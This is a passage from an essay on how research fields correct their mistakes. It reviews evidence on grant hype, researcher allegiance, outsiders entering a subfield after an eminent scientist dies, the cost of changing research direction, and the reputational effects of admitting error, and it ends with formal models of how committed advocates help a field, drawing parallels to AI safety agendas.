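Orkin and Motulsky identified most of the problems in 1995, including weak vectors, poor trial design and overselling. Their report may have moved some grant money and researchers towards basic work, but it did not stop the rush into clinical trials. Anderson's 1999 forecast suggests it also did little to restrain the field's best-known advocate.

Gelsinger's death had more effect on how people ran trials. Investigators found that many gene therapy teams had under-reported harmful side effects, and universities expanded their oversight, although more oversight could not make a vector work. Wilson's university went from four ethics boards with a staff of five in 1999 to eight boards with a staff of 23 by 2008.

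Better vectors rebuilt gene therapy, and work on them began before Gelsinger died. Verma's HIV-based vector and Wilson's AAV plans were both under way by early 1999. Gelsinger's death may have sped up the change by making adenovirus much harder to defend and by sending Wilson back to the laboratory. The leukaemias had a more direct influence, because researchers learned from them which part of the retrovirus to remove.

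If gene therapists had followed the panel's advice in full, they would probably have treated fewer people with adenovirus before 1999, and Gelsinger might not have been one of them. They might also have learned more slowly. The Paris team treated children and learned from doing so that its treatment worked and that it could cause leukaemia. The panel had argued that some problems would appear only in people.

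## What large samples show about promotion, allegiance and changing direction

When critics complained that people were overselling gene therapy, a Genzyme executive replied that a business has to get funded. Thousands of grant applications might show whether hype brings in money, which one company's experience can't. Other large studies examine whether scientists' preferences affect their results, whether eminent scientists keep newcomers away, and what researchers lose by changing subject. Nearly all of these studies are observational, meaning that nobody was assigned to promote or drop an idea, so something else may explain each pattern.

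### Do promotional words win grants?

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, searched 901,717 abstracts of projects that the NIH funded between 1985 and 2020 for 139 hype adjectives, including "novel", "crucial" and "groundbreaking". They counted an adjective as hype if they judged more than 30% of its uses promotional, meaning that the writer could have deleted the word or replaced it with a neutral one without changing the information in the sentence. The share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

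Of the 139 words, 130 became more common, by an average of 1,378%. That average exaggerates the change, because it gives equal weight to words that hardly anyone used in 1985, such as "sustainable", which appeared once. The list's total share of the text roughly doubled.

Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications, so they could not tell whether promotional words helped. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, studied both funded and rejected applications: 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 from researchers at one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They adjusted for factors including the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, age and gender. At the Danish foundation, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated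 with 46% higher odds of funding.

A typical Danish application had one promotional word in every hundred and an estimated 14.8% chance of success. An application with twice that share of promotional words had 1.46 times the odds of success, which works out to a chance of about 20%.

The gap looks much smaller in the raw data. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2024) covers 11,535 medical applications from two of the same funders. At the Danish foundation, promotional words made up 1.02% of successful applications and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a 2,900-word proposal. Both results can be right, because few applicants differ by close to a full percentage point. Most of the statistical model's explanatory power came from the applicants' earlier research and grants.

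The main doubt is whether the words themselves have any effect. The list includes "rigorous", "experienced" and "successful", and a team with a rigorous plan and an experienced leader has good reason to use those words. People with stronger ideas may also write about them more confidently.

Peng and colleagues prefer a benign explanation, that promotional language helps reviewers recognise good ideas. They found more of it in proposals that cited unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty. Successful applicants who used more of it also later published in more highly cited journals. But in the same data, a proposal's novelty had no clear link to whether it won funding. If promotional language helped mainly by drawing attention to novelty, we would expect novel proposals to do better. The measure may be too crude to detect this, or reviewers may favour novelty only when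 the proposal promotes it.

In an experiment, the team also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique". A language model then rated most of the proposals as less positive. This is unsurprising because the model was used to detect positive language, and no grant reviewers took part. A more convincing test would randomly give reviewers either the plain or the promotional version of the same proposal.

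Applicants may also be giving funders what they ask for. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, report that the NIH uses 138 of the 139 promotional words in its funding announcements. In a 2020 announcement, it told applicants to discuss their "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research". The same language has become more common in 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded projects, and Millar and colleagues suspect researchers carry it over from their applications. The trends in applications and abstracts match closely, but any two trends that rise over the same 35 years will tend to match.

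Chatbots have since made polished prose much easier to produce. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) describes a study by Dashun Wang, Yifan Qian and colleagues in which NIH proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding. There was no such link at the NSF. The AI-assisted proposals also resembled recently funded work more closely, so reviewers may have been rewarding familiar ideas as much as good writing.

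None of these studies measures overselling directly. A proposal full of words like "innovative" can still promise only what the team later delivers, and a plainly worded forecast can be wildly wrong. Measuring overselling would require comparing what applicants promised with what they produced.

### Does the researcher's preferred therapy win?

Psychotherapy researchers have long run trials that compare two treatments, often with a known preference for one. This preference, called researcher allegiance, seems to predict the results. In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) reviewed 29 comparisons. They judged allegiance from the published papers, asked colleagues who knew the researchers well, and asked the researchers themselves. Together the three measures accounted for 69% of the variation in which treatment did better and by how much.

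That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Later estimates are far lower. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled the 30 existing meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of many trials, and found a correlation of about 0.26. That accounts for only 7% of the variation. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research* describes the overall relationship as moderate and rather robust.

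In 100 trials that each produce a winner, the researcher's preferred therapy would win about 50 if allegiance made no difference. It would win about 63 with a correlation of 0.26 and about 92 with Luborsky's 0.83.

Luborsky's figure is probably too high. It rests on only 29 comparisons, and the colleagues and researchers gave their ratings after the trials were over. A researcher whose therapy did better in the trial may remember having believed in it all along. The published papers have the same problem, because researchers usually write them once they know the results.

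Researchers who study allegiance also have allegiances of their own. The blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) highlights a finding from Munder's review that meta-analysts who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find it.

The whole pattern could also arise without researchers' preferences influencing their results. If one therapy really is better, good researchers will notice, come to prefer it, and then run trials in which it wins.

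Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this idea by comparing only therapies that seem to work equally well, in this case different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. If researchers simply preferred whatever worked best, allegiance should have predicted nothing here, but it still accounted for about 12% of the variation. This is good evidence that the innocent explanation is incomplete, provided the therapies really were equally effective.

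Researchers can bias a comparison without being dishonest. For example, they may give their own therapy to keen, well-trained therapists and the rival one to therapists with too many patients. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons, checked for such weaknesses, including how many patients each therapist had and whether the researchers assigned patients at random. Its results supported the idea that poor methods contribute to the link between researchers' allegiance and their results. Selective publication could also contribute, if researchers don't publish trials in which their preferred therapy does worse.

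All this makes bias likely, but experiments can't test whether a researcher's lifelong commitment causes it, because nobody can assign such a commitment at random. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* therefore urges readers to distinguish a potential confound from a proven cause.

A machine-learning researcher can tilt a comparison in much the same way, by spending months tuning a new method and an afternoon tuning the baseline. Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, but reported that simple linear probes beat them. That result is reassuring because it goes against the team's allegiance, which makes it harder to dismiss as bias.

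### What happens when an eminent scientist dies?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Later studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) then asked who works on a subject after its leading figure dies, a related question about more ordinary research.

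They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. For each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life, the team used software from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find the papers closest in topic. They treated each set as a subfield, which typically had about 60 papers by the time the scientist died.

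Subfields grow and fade whether or not a leading scientist dies, so the team needed to estimate what would have happened if the scientist had lived. It matched each paper with others from the same journal and year, led by living scientists of similar age and eminence. For example, a 1998 paper on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was matched with one on hepatitis C led by Alan Perelson.

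The calculation compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose that outsiders publish 100 papers a year in each of two subfields. The leading scientist in one of them then dies, and outsiders' output falls to 87 papers there and to 80 in the other. Outsiders published about 9% more in the first subfield than they would have if the scientist had lived, although looking only at that subfield would suggest that the death had reduced their output by 13%.

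After a scientist's death, people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. Former collaborators published 20.7% less. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so total output rose by around 5%, though that estimate is uncertain.

Outsiders published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%, while their number of rarely cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people new to the subfield, who worked on its central topics but drew on literature from outside it.

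The evidence that the deaths caused these changes is fairly strong. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths beforehand, and the pattern also appears when scientists died suddenly, with no chance to choose a successor. The reason for the changes is less clear. Fewer than 1% of the dead scientists sat on NIH grant panels, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that they had used money or journals to block newcomers. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. However, fewer outsiders arrived where the scientist's close collaborators controlled grants or journals, or where the subfield was especially tight-knit.

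Scientists who say that amyloid researchers shut them out point to rejected papers and grant applications. If Azoulay and colleagues are right, a field can also lose people who never apply.

These results do not show that the dead scientists' ideas were wrong. Newcomers might have built on correct findings, asked different questions or brought better techniques, and citations measure attention more than truth. The newcomers would presumably have done something useful elsewhere, so another subfield may have lost useful work. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". That seems a reasonable guess, but the data do not show how long would be right. The researchers also warned against applying the results to fields organised very differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

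### What does it cost to change direction?

Leaving a disappointing agenda can hurt a researcher's career. For *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents. They found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their new papers were to be among the 5% most cited in their field and year. About 7% of papers with the smallest moves reached that level, compared with about 2% of those with the largest.

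To measure the distance, they compared the journals a new paper cites with the journals the researcher had cited before:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here *a* and *b* list the share of references that go to each journal in the old and new work. The distance is 0 if the mix is the same and 1 if there is no overlap. Suppose 80% of a researcher's references used to go to a physics journal and 20% to a computing journal, and the shares are now reversed. The distance is 1 − (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.53.

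One confounder is that researchers may change direction because their work is going badly, in which case their later papers might have done poorly in any field. The COVID-19 pandemic helps test this explanation because it drew many researchers into a new subject for reasons unrelated to their own success. Papers on COVID-19 attracted many citations overall, but researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject still did worse than those whose work was closer to it.

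In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the working paper's data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also questioned its use of journals instead of fields and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty.

Other studies suggest that changing direction is hardest early in a career. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares researchers with themselves at different times and finds that their papers receive about 25% more citations when they specialise more. This advantage shrinks with experience. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists switch topics less than others in their first 12 years and more than others after that. Some young scientists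 may switch often because they have chosen a very difficult area, in which case switching is a symptom of low productivity and not the cause.

If the pattern is real, the originators of an agenda could often leave it more easily than the students they recruited. The originators may have other reasons to stay, such as having their names attached to it.

The pivot penalty is also an average, and the average researcher who stays isn't working on a failing agenda. A researcher whose agenda is failing should compare the penalty for leaving with the prospects of staying, which may be worse. A move can also help the field even if it hurts the researcher who makes it.

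The penalty may be compatible with the success of the newcomers that Azoulay and colleagues studied, because those newcomers kept drawing on the literature they already knew. By a measure based on the journals people cite, many of them may hardly have changed direction. This suggests that researchers who have to leave an agenda could do better by applying what they already know to a new problem than by starting again.

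### How much of this is cause and effect?

Together, these findings describe a field that would have trouble correcting its mistakes. Promotion brings in money, methods tend to win comparisons run by their originators, outsiders stay away, and people who leave are cited less.

The strength of the evidence varies a lot from step to step. The study of deaths comes closest to a natural experiment, although a death is not the same as a living scientist stepping back or admitting a mistake. The pandemic makes a causal explanation for the pivot penalty more plausible. Bias probably explains part of the allegiance effect, but nobody knows how much. The evidence that promotional words themselves win grants is the weakest, since a better idea could produce both the confident language and the funding. Each study also followed different people, so nobody has shown that the same researchers go through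 all four steps.

There seem to be no comparable studies of AI safety researchers. Their field is young, so few of its leading figures have died, and much of its work appears on forums where citation counts mean little. Grantmakers publish many of the grants they make but rarely the applications they reject, which Peng and colleagues needed for their study. A few large funders could fill this gap by giving researchers access to anonymised applications.

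A study of allegiance would be easier, because it could use published papers. For each paper that compares a safety method with a baseline, researchers could record whether its authors invented the method, how much they tuned the method and the baseline, and which performed better. The researchers could then check whether the same methods do as well when other people test them.

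## Does advocacy or admitting error cost a researcher trust?

Researchers who move to a distant subject tend to be cited less. Many researchers also fear that people will stop trusting them if they campaign for something or admit they were wrong. Psychologists have tested whether this happens among the public and other scientists, but much less among funders, whose trust matters most to researchers seeking funding for an agenda.

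### Advocating for a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions. In the mildest, Wilson only reported a finding. In others, he discussed policy options, urged people to act or called for a particular policy. One of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

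According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, the 1,235 participants found Wilson less credible in only one version, where he wanted new nuclear power plants built. His credibility didn't fall when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants, which suggests people were reacting to nuclear power and not to advocacy in general.

*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything they liked. The participants had read one post by a stranger, with nobody arguing back, whereas a real campaigner may post for years and acquire opponents.

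The same group then tested four topics on 2,453 Americans in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). Wilson's newspaper article either gave only information or added a mild or controversial proposal. His credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale when he proposed making flu shots compulsory. But it rose by 0.26 points when he proposed limiting coastal building to reduce storm damage, although people considered that proposal controversial too. The mild proposals never lowered his credibility. The group later found errors in its data and published new figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), but these conclusions did not change.

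A later experiment, which Floyd Zhang reported in 2023, was less reassuring. He told Americans that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Supporters of Donald Trump then trusted the journal less and became less interested in its information about COVID-19. A journal backing a candidate is different from a scientist backing a policy, but in all three experiments the damage seems to have depended on what the audience thought of the cause.

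### Promoting one's own findings

Researchers who advocate for their own agenda usually promote something more personal than a carbon limit, so listeners have an obvious reason to suspect self-interest. None of these experiments tested this situation directly.

Beall and colleagues asked participants why they thought Wilson had written his article. On every topic, people who thought he wanted to promote himself found him less credible. In the corrected figures, each extra point of suspicion on a seven-point scale went with a credibility rating about 0.1 points lower. Someone who was sure he was promoting himself would rate him roughly 0.6 points below someone who was sure he wasn't, if they agreed about his other motives. The belief that he wanted to serve the public mattered about three times as much. But the study didn't assign these beliefs at random, so some participants may have suspected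 Wilson's motives because they already distrusted him.

Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, came closer. They gave German speakers an invented interview in which a psychologist talked about one of his old studies. In one version he said he had no doubts about the findings and considered them definite, in another he had some doubts and called them preliminary, and in a third he said nothing either way. The 288 participants then rated him on six-point scales.

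| | "Definite" | Said nothing | "Preliminary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Expressing certainty lowered his ratings by about half a point on each scale, while expressing doubt did not reliably raise them compared with saying nothing. This suggests that researchers should avoid overclaiming, but it is little evidence that modesty increases trust.

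Most of the participants were students, and they were judging a man who had made a point of calling his own results final. Originators seldom do that and are more likely to say that the results so far are limited but the prospects are excellent, as Amodei did about interpretability. A listener can't yet know whether such a forecast is overconfident, so any loss of trust may come years later, if the forecast fails.

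In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 337 participants, the psychologist either admitted that his old study had weaknesses or insisted that it had none. The admission made him seem more honest and well-meaning, and no less expert. Another group, however, had found that when a science blogger admitted to overgeneralising some results, readers thought the blogger more honest but less expert. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that their psychologist seemed no less expert because he said he now knew more about methods, whereas the blogger seemed merely careless.

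The blogger's mistake is the one that resembles overselling. Redwood made a similar mistake, and even its critics gave it credit for changing course. But those critics were specialists, who may judge such things differently from a blog's readers.

### What other scientists say they would think

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, surveyed 281 published scientists, most of them probably psychologists. Half imagined that another laboratory had failed to replicate a finding of their own that they were proud of. The other half imagined this happening to another scientist. In each group, some read that the original researcher had posted an admission ("it looks like I was wrong about the effect"), and the rest read that the researcher still thought the effect was real.

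Fetterman and Sassenberg asked scientists to imagine that a finding had failed to replicate and to rate the damage to the researcher's reputation from 1 to 5. Those who imagined their own finding gave an average rating of 2.87, compared with 2.24 for those who imagined a colleague's. Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication will damage their reputation.

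Some of that gap could come from respondents underestimating their own harshness. The first group predicted what "other scientists" would think, while the second said what they themselves would think, and people tend to describe themselves as fairer than they are. Many respondents had also come to the survey through Twitter, where supporters of replication were active. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* argues from other survey evidence that researchers may have some grounds for their fears.

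The comparison between admitting and refusing is more reliable, because both groups were judging a colleague. Damage averaged 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a refusal. Refusing mostly made people suspect the original finding and think less of the researcher as a scientist. It had no clear effect on whether they would want to work with the researcher. Scientists who imagined their own case expected an admission to make almost no difference overall.

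In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked the same questions of a main sample of 4,786 American adults and a separate sample of 313 psychology researchers. Participants read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, rated X's ability and ethics, and then rated X again after various later events.

Among the public, X's reputation fell when somebody else failed to repeat the result, and fell further if X criticised the attempt. It rose above its starting point if X agreed that the result might be wrong, or ran another study to find out why the two results differed. X did especially well by publishing a failure to repeat their own result, which raised ratings of X's ethics by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 when an independent researcher confirmed the finding.

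X's reputation suffered most when X published the result and moved on to other questions without following it up. This lowered ratings of X's ability by 0.50 standard deviations and of X's ethics by 0.40. The researchers broadly agreed with the public about the other events but were more forgiving of this one, perhaps because so many of them have done it. An AI safety team that quietly stops mentioning an agenda is doing something similar, and its colleagues may not hold it against the team.

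Ebersole and colleagues also asked people to compare a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. The researchers who responded thought the scientist with certain results was better and more ethical, and they were more than twice as likely to say they should be like that scientist as like the other. But they expected the scientist with exciting results to have a better chance of getting a job, keeping it and becoming celebrated.

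The survey respondents weren't awarding posts or grants and risked nothing by expressing approval, so a scientist can win colleagues' approval and still lose an appointment. The nearest evidence about funders is the link Peng and colleagues found between promotional language and winning grants, which weakly suggests that funders don't penalize advocacy.

### What happens to citations after a retraction

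Citations show how scientists respond when a real colleague's work is retracted. A journal retracts a paper, or formally withdraws it, after its authors or somebody else reports a problem. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, asked whether a retraction also reduces citations to the authors' earlier, unretracted papers. They followed 1,737 authors with one retraction each, and matched each earlier paper with papers from the same field and year that had been gathering citations at the same pace.

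When the authors had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers lost 6.9% of their citations on average, and 12.5% after five years or more. A typical author had about 26 earlier papers, and each lost roughly 0.09 citations a year, so together they lost about 2.4 a year. The retracted paper itself lost 2.9.

When researchers had reported the problem in a retracted paper themselves, Lu and colleagues could detect no loss of citations to those researchers' earlier work. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations whether or not the researchers had reported the problem. Admitting the error seems to have protected the researchers' reputation for their other work.

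Researchers who report their own mistakes may usually have made honest ones, while outsiders may catch most of the fraud. If so, readers may have been punishing fraud rather than the failure to report an error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reported errors may have been more innocent. Separating these explanations would require comparing honest errors that researchers reported themselves with equally honest errors that others exposed.

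In 2017 Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger sorted retractions by cause. Overall, citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by about 10% after a retraction. The penalty was larger for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones after misconduct, but there was no sign of this difference after honest mistakes. This should reassure a well-known researcher who has to admit an error in an agenda they originated.

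The size of these penalties is uncertain. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* reports no significant loss of citations for scholars accused of scientific misconduct. The estimate for their unretracted papers was negative but too imprecise to rule out a modest penalty.

A retraction can also hurt other researchers in the field. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) found that citations to earlier papers on related subjects fell by 5–10% after a retraction, and by more when the cause was misconduct. Colleagues who share an agenda therefore have their own reason to prefer that its originator keep quiet about errors.

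All of this is harder to apply to an agenda that merely underdelivers, because no journal can retract an agenda. Such an agenda may be most like a finding that other laboratories fail to replicate. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, while earlier studies suggest that a failed replication has little or no effect. If disappointing agendas are treated the same way, a researcher who proposed one and stays silent about its shortcomings may keep collecting citations for years.

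### Why most doubts stay private

If admitting error loses researchers so little trust, we would expect to see more of it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 316 scientists, many of them psychologists, for the Loss-of-Confidence Project. Of these, 44% (roughly 140) had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings, but only 17% of that group (about 24 people) had said so publicly. Even they had mostly done so somewhere unconnected to the original paper, such as in a talk or a social media post.

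The others could give several reasons for their silence:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to say it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to say it | 25% |
| Worried how people would see it | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation came last. People may not like to admit to that fear, even anonymously, but the answers suggest that telling scientists they overestimate the damage would change only some of their minds. Being unsure is probably an even bigger obstacle for the originator of an agenda, because a single finding can turn out to rest on a programming error, whereas an agenda usually falls short gradually and there is always another version to try.

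The survey reached people through social media and mailing lists, so it probably attracted those who already cared about the subject. The 44% may be too high for scientists in general.

Rohrer and colleagues also invited psychologists to explain in print why they no longer believed one of their own findings. They accepted only cases where the writer took responsibility for the mistake. About 12% of survey respondents had a case that would have qualified, but the open call produced just 13 statements, even though it also went to many people outside the survey.

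The statements contain information that only the authors had. Simine Vazire wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported and had chosen the ones that made the most striking contrast. That paper had 740 citations, and no reader could have known what she left out. Julia Strand discovered that a timer in her experiment had slowed people's responses in one condition, producing the whole effect. Another team could have spent months failing to repeat her result without learning why.

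Seven of the 13 described some version of what Vazire did, which psychologists call p-hacking, where a researcher has enough freedom in analysing the data to find a significant result by chance. Most of the writers hadn't meant to mislead anybody. Richard Lucas still found his reason for excluding certain participants convincing, but realised he would never have looked for it if the results had come out as he wanted.

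### Power posing

Rohrer's project began with a discussion of a statement by Dana Carney, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2010, Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published an experiment in which 42 people held either expansive or hunched postures for two minutes. The expansive "power poses" appeared to raise testosterone, lower the stress hormone cortisol and make people more willing to gamble. Cuddy's 2012 talk about the idea became one of the most-watched TED talks, and she later wrote a bestselling book.

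In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people. Those in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their willingness to gamble did not change. The following year Carney announced that she no longer believed the effects were real and that she had stopped studying and teaching them.

She also disclosed that the team had added participants in batches and checked the results as they went. A researcher who checks five times, and stops at the first significant result, will find a non-existent effect about 14% of the time instead of the usual 5%. The team had also asked several questions about how powerful people felt and reported the ones that showed an effect.

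Cuddy disagreed. In 2018 she and two colleagues published an analysis of 55 studies and argued that it showed strong evidence that posture affects people, especially how powerful they feel. Ranehill's results support her on feelings. But many of these studies compared an expansive posture with a hunched one and had no neutral group, so the difference could mean that hunching makes people feel worse. Cuddy had also narrowed her claim by giving up the hormone effects, which had made the original paper remarkable. By Lakatos's standard, that was a retreat.

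Carney's statement won wide praise from reformers and inspired Rohrer and colleagues to invite others to follow her example. Cuddy, who defended the work, endured years of harsh criticism online and left her tenure-track post at Harvard in 2017. This contrast doesn't necessarily mean that admitting error is better for a researcher's reputation than defending the work.

But Carney had much less to give up. Cuddy was the public face of power posing, so critics were already targeting her before Carney spoke, and she would have lost the subject of her talk and her book if she had reversed her position. We can't tell from this case how colleagues would have treated Cuddy if she had recanted. It does show that two people with access to the same data can honestly disagree about whether an idea has failed, and that the one with the larger public stake kept defending it.

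### Should researchers declare a favourite theory?

Medical journals ask authors to declare payments from drug companies. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, argued in 2005 that belief in a theory, or commitment to one's own earlier findings, can bias results even without payment. In a 2018 article on nutrition research, he and John Trepanowski proposed that scientists also disclose their advocacy work and, where relevant, their own diets. For example, a committed vegan who publishes on the harms of meat would disclose being vegan.

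Lisa Bero, who studies bias in medical research, objects to treating such commitments as conflicts of interest. She and Quinn Grundy argued in 2016 that every researcher has beliefs and hopes, and that a category that includes everybody is useless. Scientists can't give up having a point of view the way they can refuse a company's money. Bero and Grundy also worried that the broader definition would distract from money, which journals and universities can do something about, and would push people to reveal private matters such as religion. They preferred to address intellectual bias by using sound methods and including people with different views.

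The two sides disagree more about what to call bias than about bias itself. The psychotherapy trials suggest that Ioannidis is right to worry. But Bero's point about money is relevant in AI safety, where an originator may hold shares in a company that sells the models. A disclosure form that listed those shares next to a preference for interpretability research would make the two look like the same kind of interest.

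A declaration would also tell readers little about an originator whose name is already on the agenda, because they know about the interest and can discount for it. It would help more when the commitment is hidden, such as when an anonymous reviewer has spent ten years on a rival method or a grant adviser's former students would receive the money.

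## Models of when committed advocates help a field

Bero and Grundy hoped that research fields could handle their members' commitments by including people with different views. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models to work out when that succeeds. These models can't establish what happened in a real field, but they show the conditions under which commitment helps. Those conditions are hard to pick out in a history like that of the amyloid hypothesis, where money, careers and evidence all changed together.

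### Dividing the work between approaches

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning substances release something called phlogiston, but by 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that a single experiment had moved the evidence for phlogiston from 51% to 49%. If every chemist worked on whichever theory the evidence favored, all of them would have switched from phlogiston to the new chemistry soon after the experiment. Kitcher thought that with the evidence so close, the field would do better if some of them were slower to switch.

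He also pointed to continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea anyway, and it turned out to be right.

A small example shows what a field can gain from committed advocates. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. Approach A has a 70% chance of success once six people work on it, and extra people add nothing. Approach B has a 30% chance with four people and no chance with fewer. If everyone works on A, the field has a 70% chance of solving the problem. If six work on A and four on B, and the outcomes are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 79%, because the field fails only if both approaches fail.

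The field still gains if four of the ten researchers work on B, even if all ten agree that A is better. Laudan's distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it allows for this, but it doesn't explain why anyone would volunteer for the worse approach.

Kitcher's explanation was ambition. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. To simplify the calculation, Kitcher assumed that the two approaches never both succeed. If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 7% chance of the prize (0.7/10). If four leave together for B, each of the four has a 7.5% chance (0.3/4), so they gain by leaving.

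However, individuals acting separately would neither reach this split nor keep it. Nobody gains by being the only one to leave A, because B needs four people. Once four have left, each would do better by going back, since the seventh person on A has a 10% chance (0.7/7). Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory, whose director takes the students along when changing direction. A laboratory of four that moves together gains by switching to B and loses by returning. He concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a field more flexible.

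Even this depends on his simplification. If both approaches can succeed, and each is equally likely to succeed first when both do, the team on B has a 19.5% chance of winning the prize. That is the 9% chance that only B succeeds, plus half of the 21% chance that both do. Each member's chance is then below 5%, and a director who cared only about the prize would keep the laboratory on A.

Now suppose that the director wrongly believes B has a 50% chance of success. She calculates that her team would win the prize 32.5% of the time, or about 8% for each member, so she moves everyone to B. Her overconfidence raises the field's chance of success from 70% to 79%. This is probably the best argument for the committed originator, and it holds even if nobody outside her laboratory shares her opinion of B.

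Overconfidence about A has the opposite effect. If A's advocates convince everyone that it has an 80% chance, staying with A seems worth 8% to each person, and the four no longer want to leave, even under Kitcher's simplification. Exaggeration can therefore help a field when it comes from backers of a neglected approach, but harm it when it comes from backers of the dominant one.

Scientific credit usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first, and runners-up get little. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended this custom as a way of spreading researchers across programmes to maximise the benefit to society. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes the winning results can be replicated, while the custom discourages researchers from checking. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*,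 add that credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads. A researcher who leaves the leading programme for an obscure one may therefore have less to gain than Kitcher's model suggests.

### Stubborn researchers who keep an option alive

In Kitcher's model, researchers know the odds from the start. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, was interested in fields that have to discover the odds as they go, and his example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They took about thirty years to find out that the idea was right.

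In the model Zollman published in 2010, each researcher repeatedly chooses between two methods, tries whichever currently seems better, and shares the results with certain colleagues. For each method, a researcher's opinion consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like a remembered count of successes and failures. The researcher expects the method to succeed at a rate of α/(α + β). After *n* trials with *s* successes, the numbers become:

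new α = α + s

new β = β + n − s

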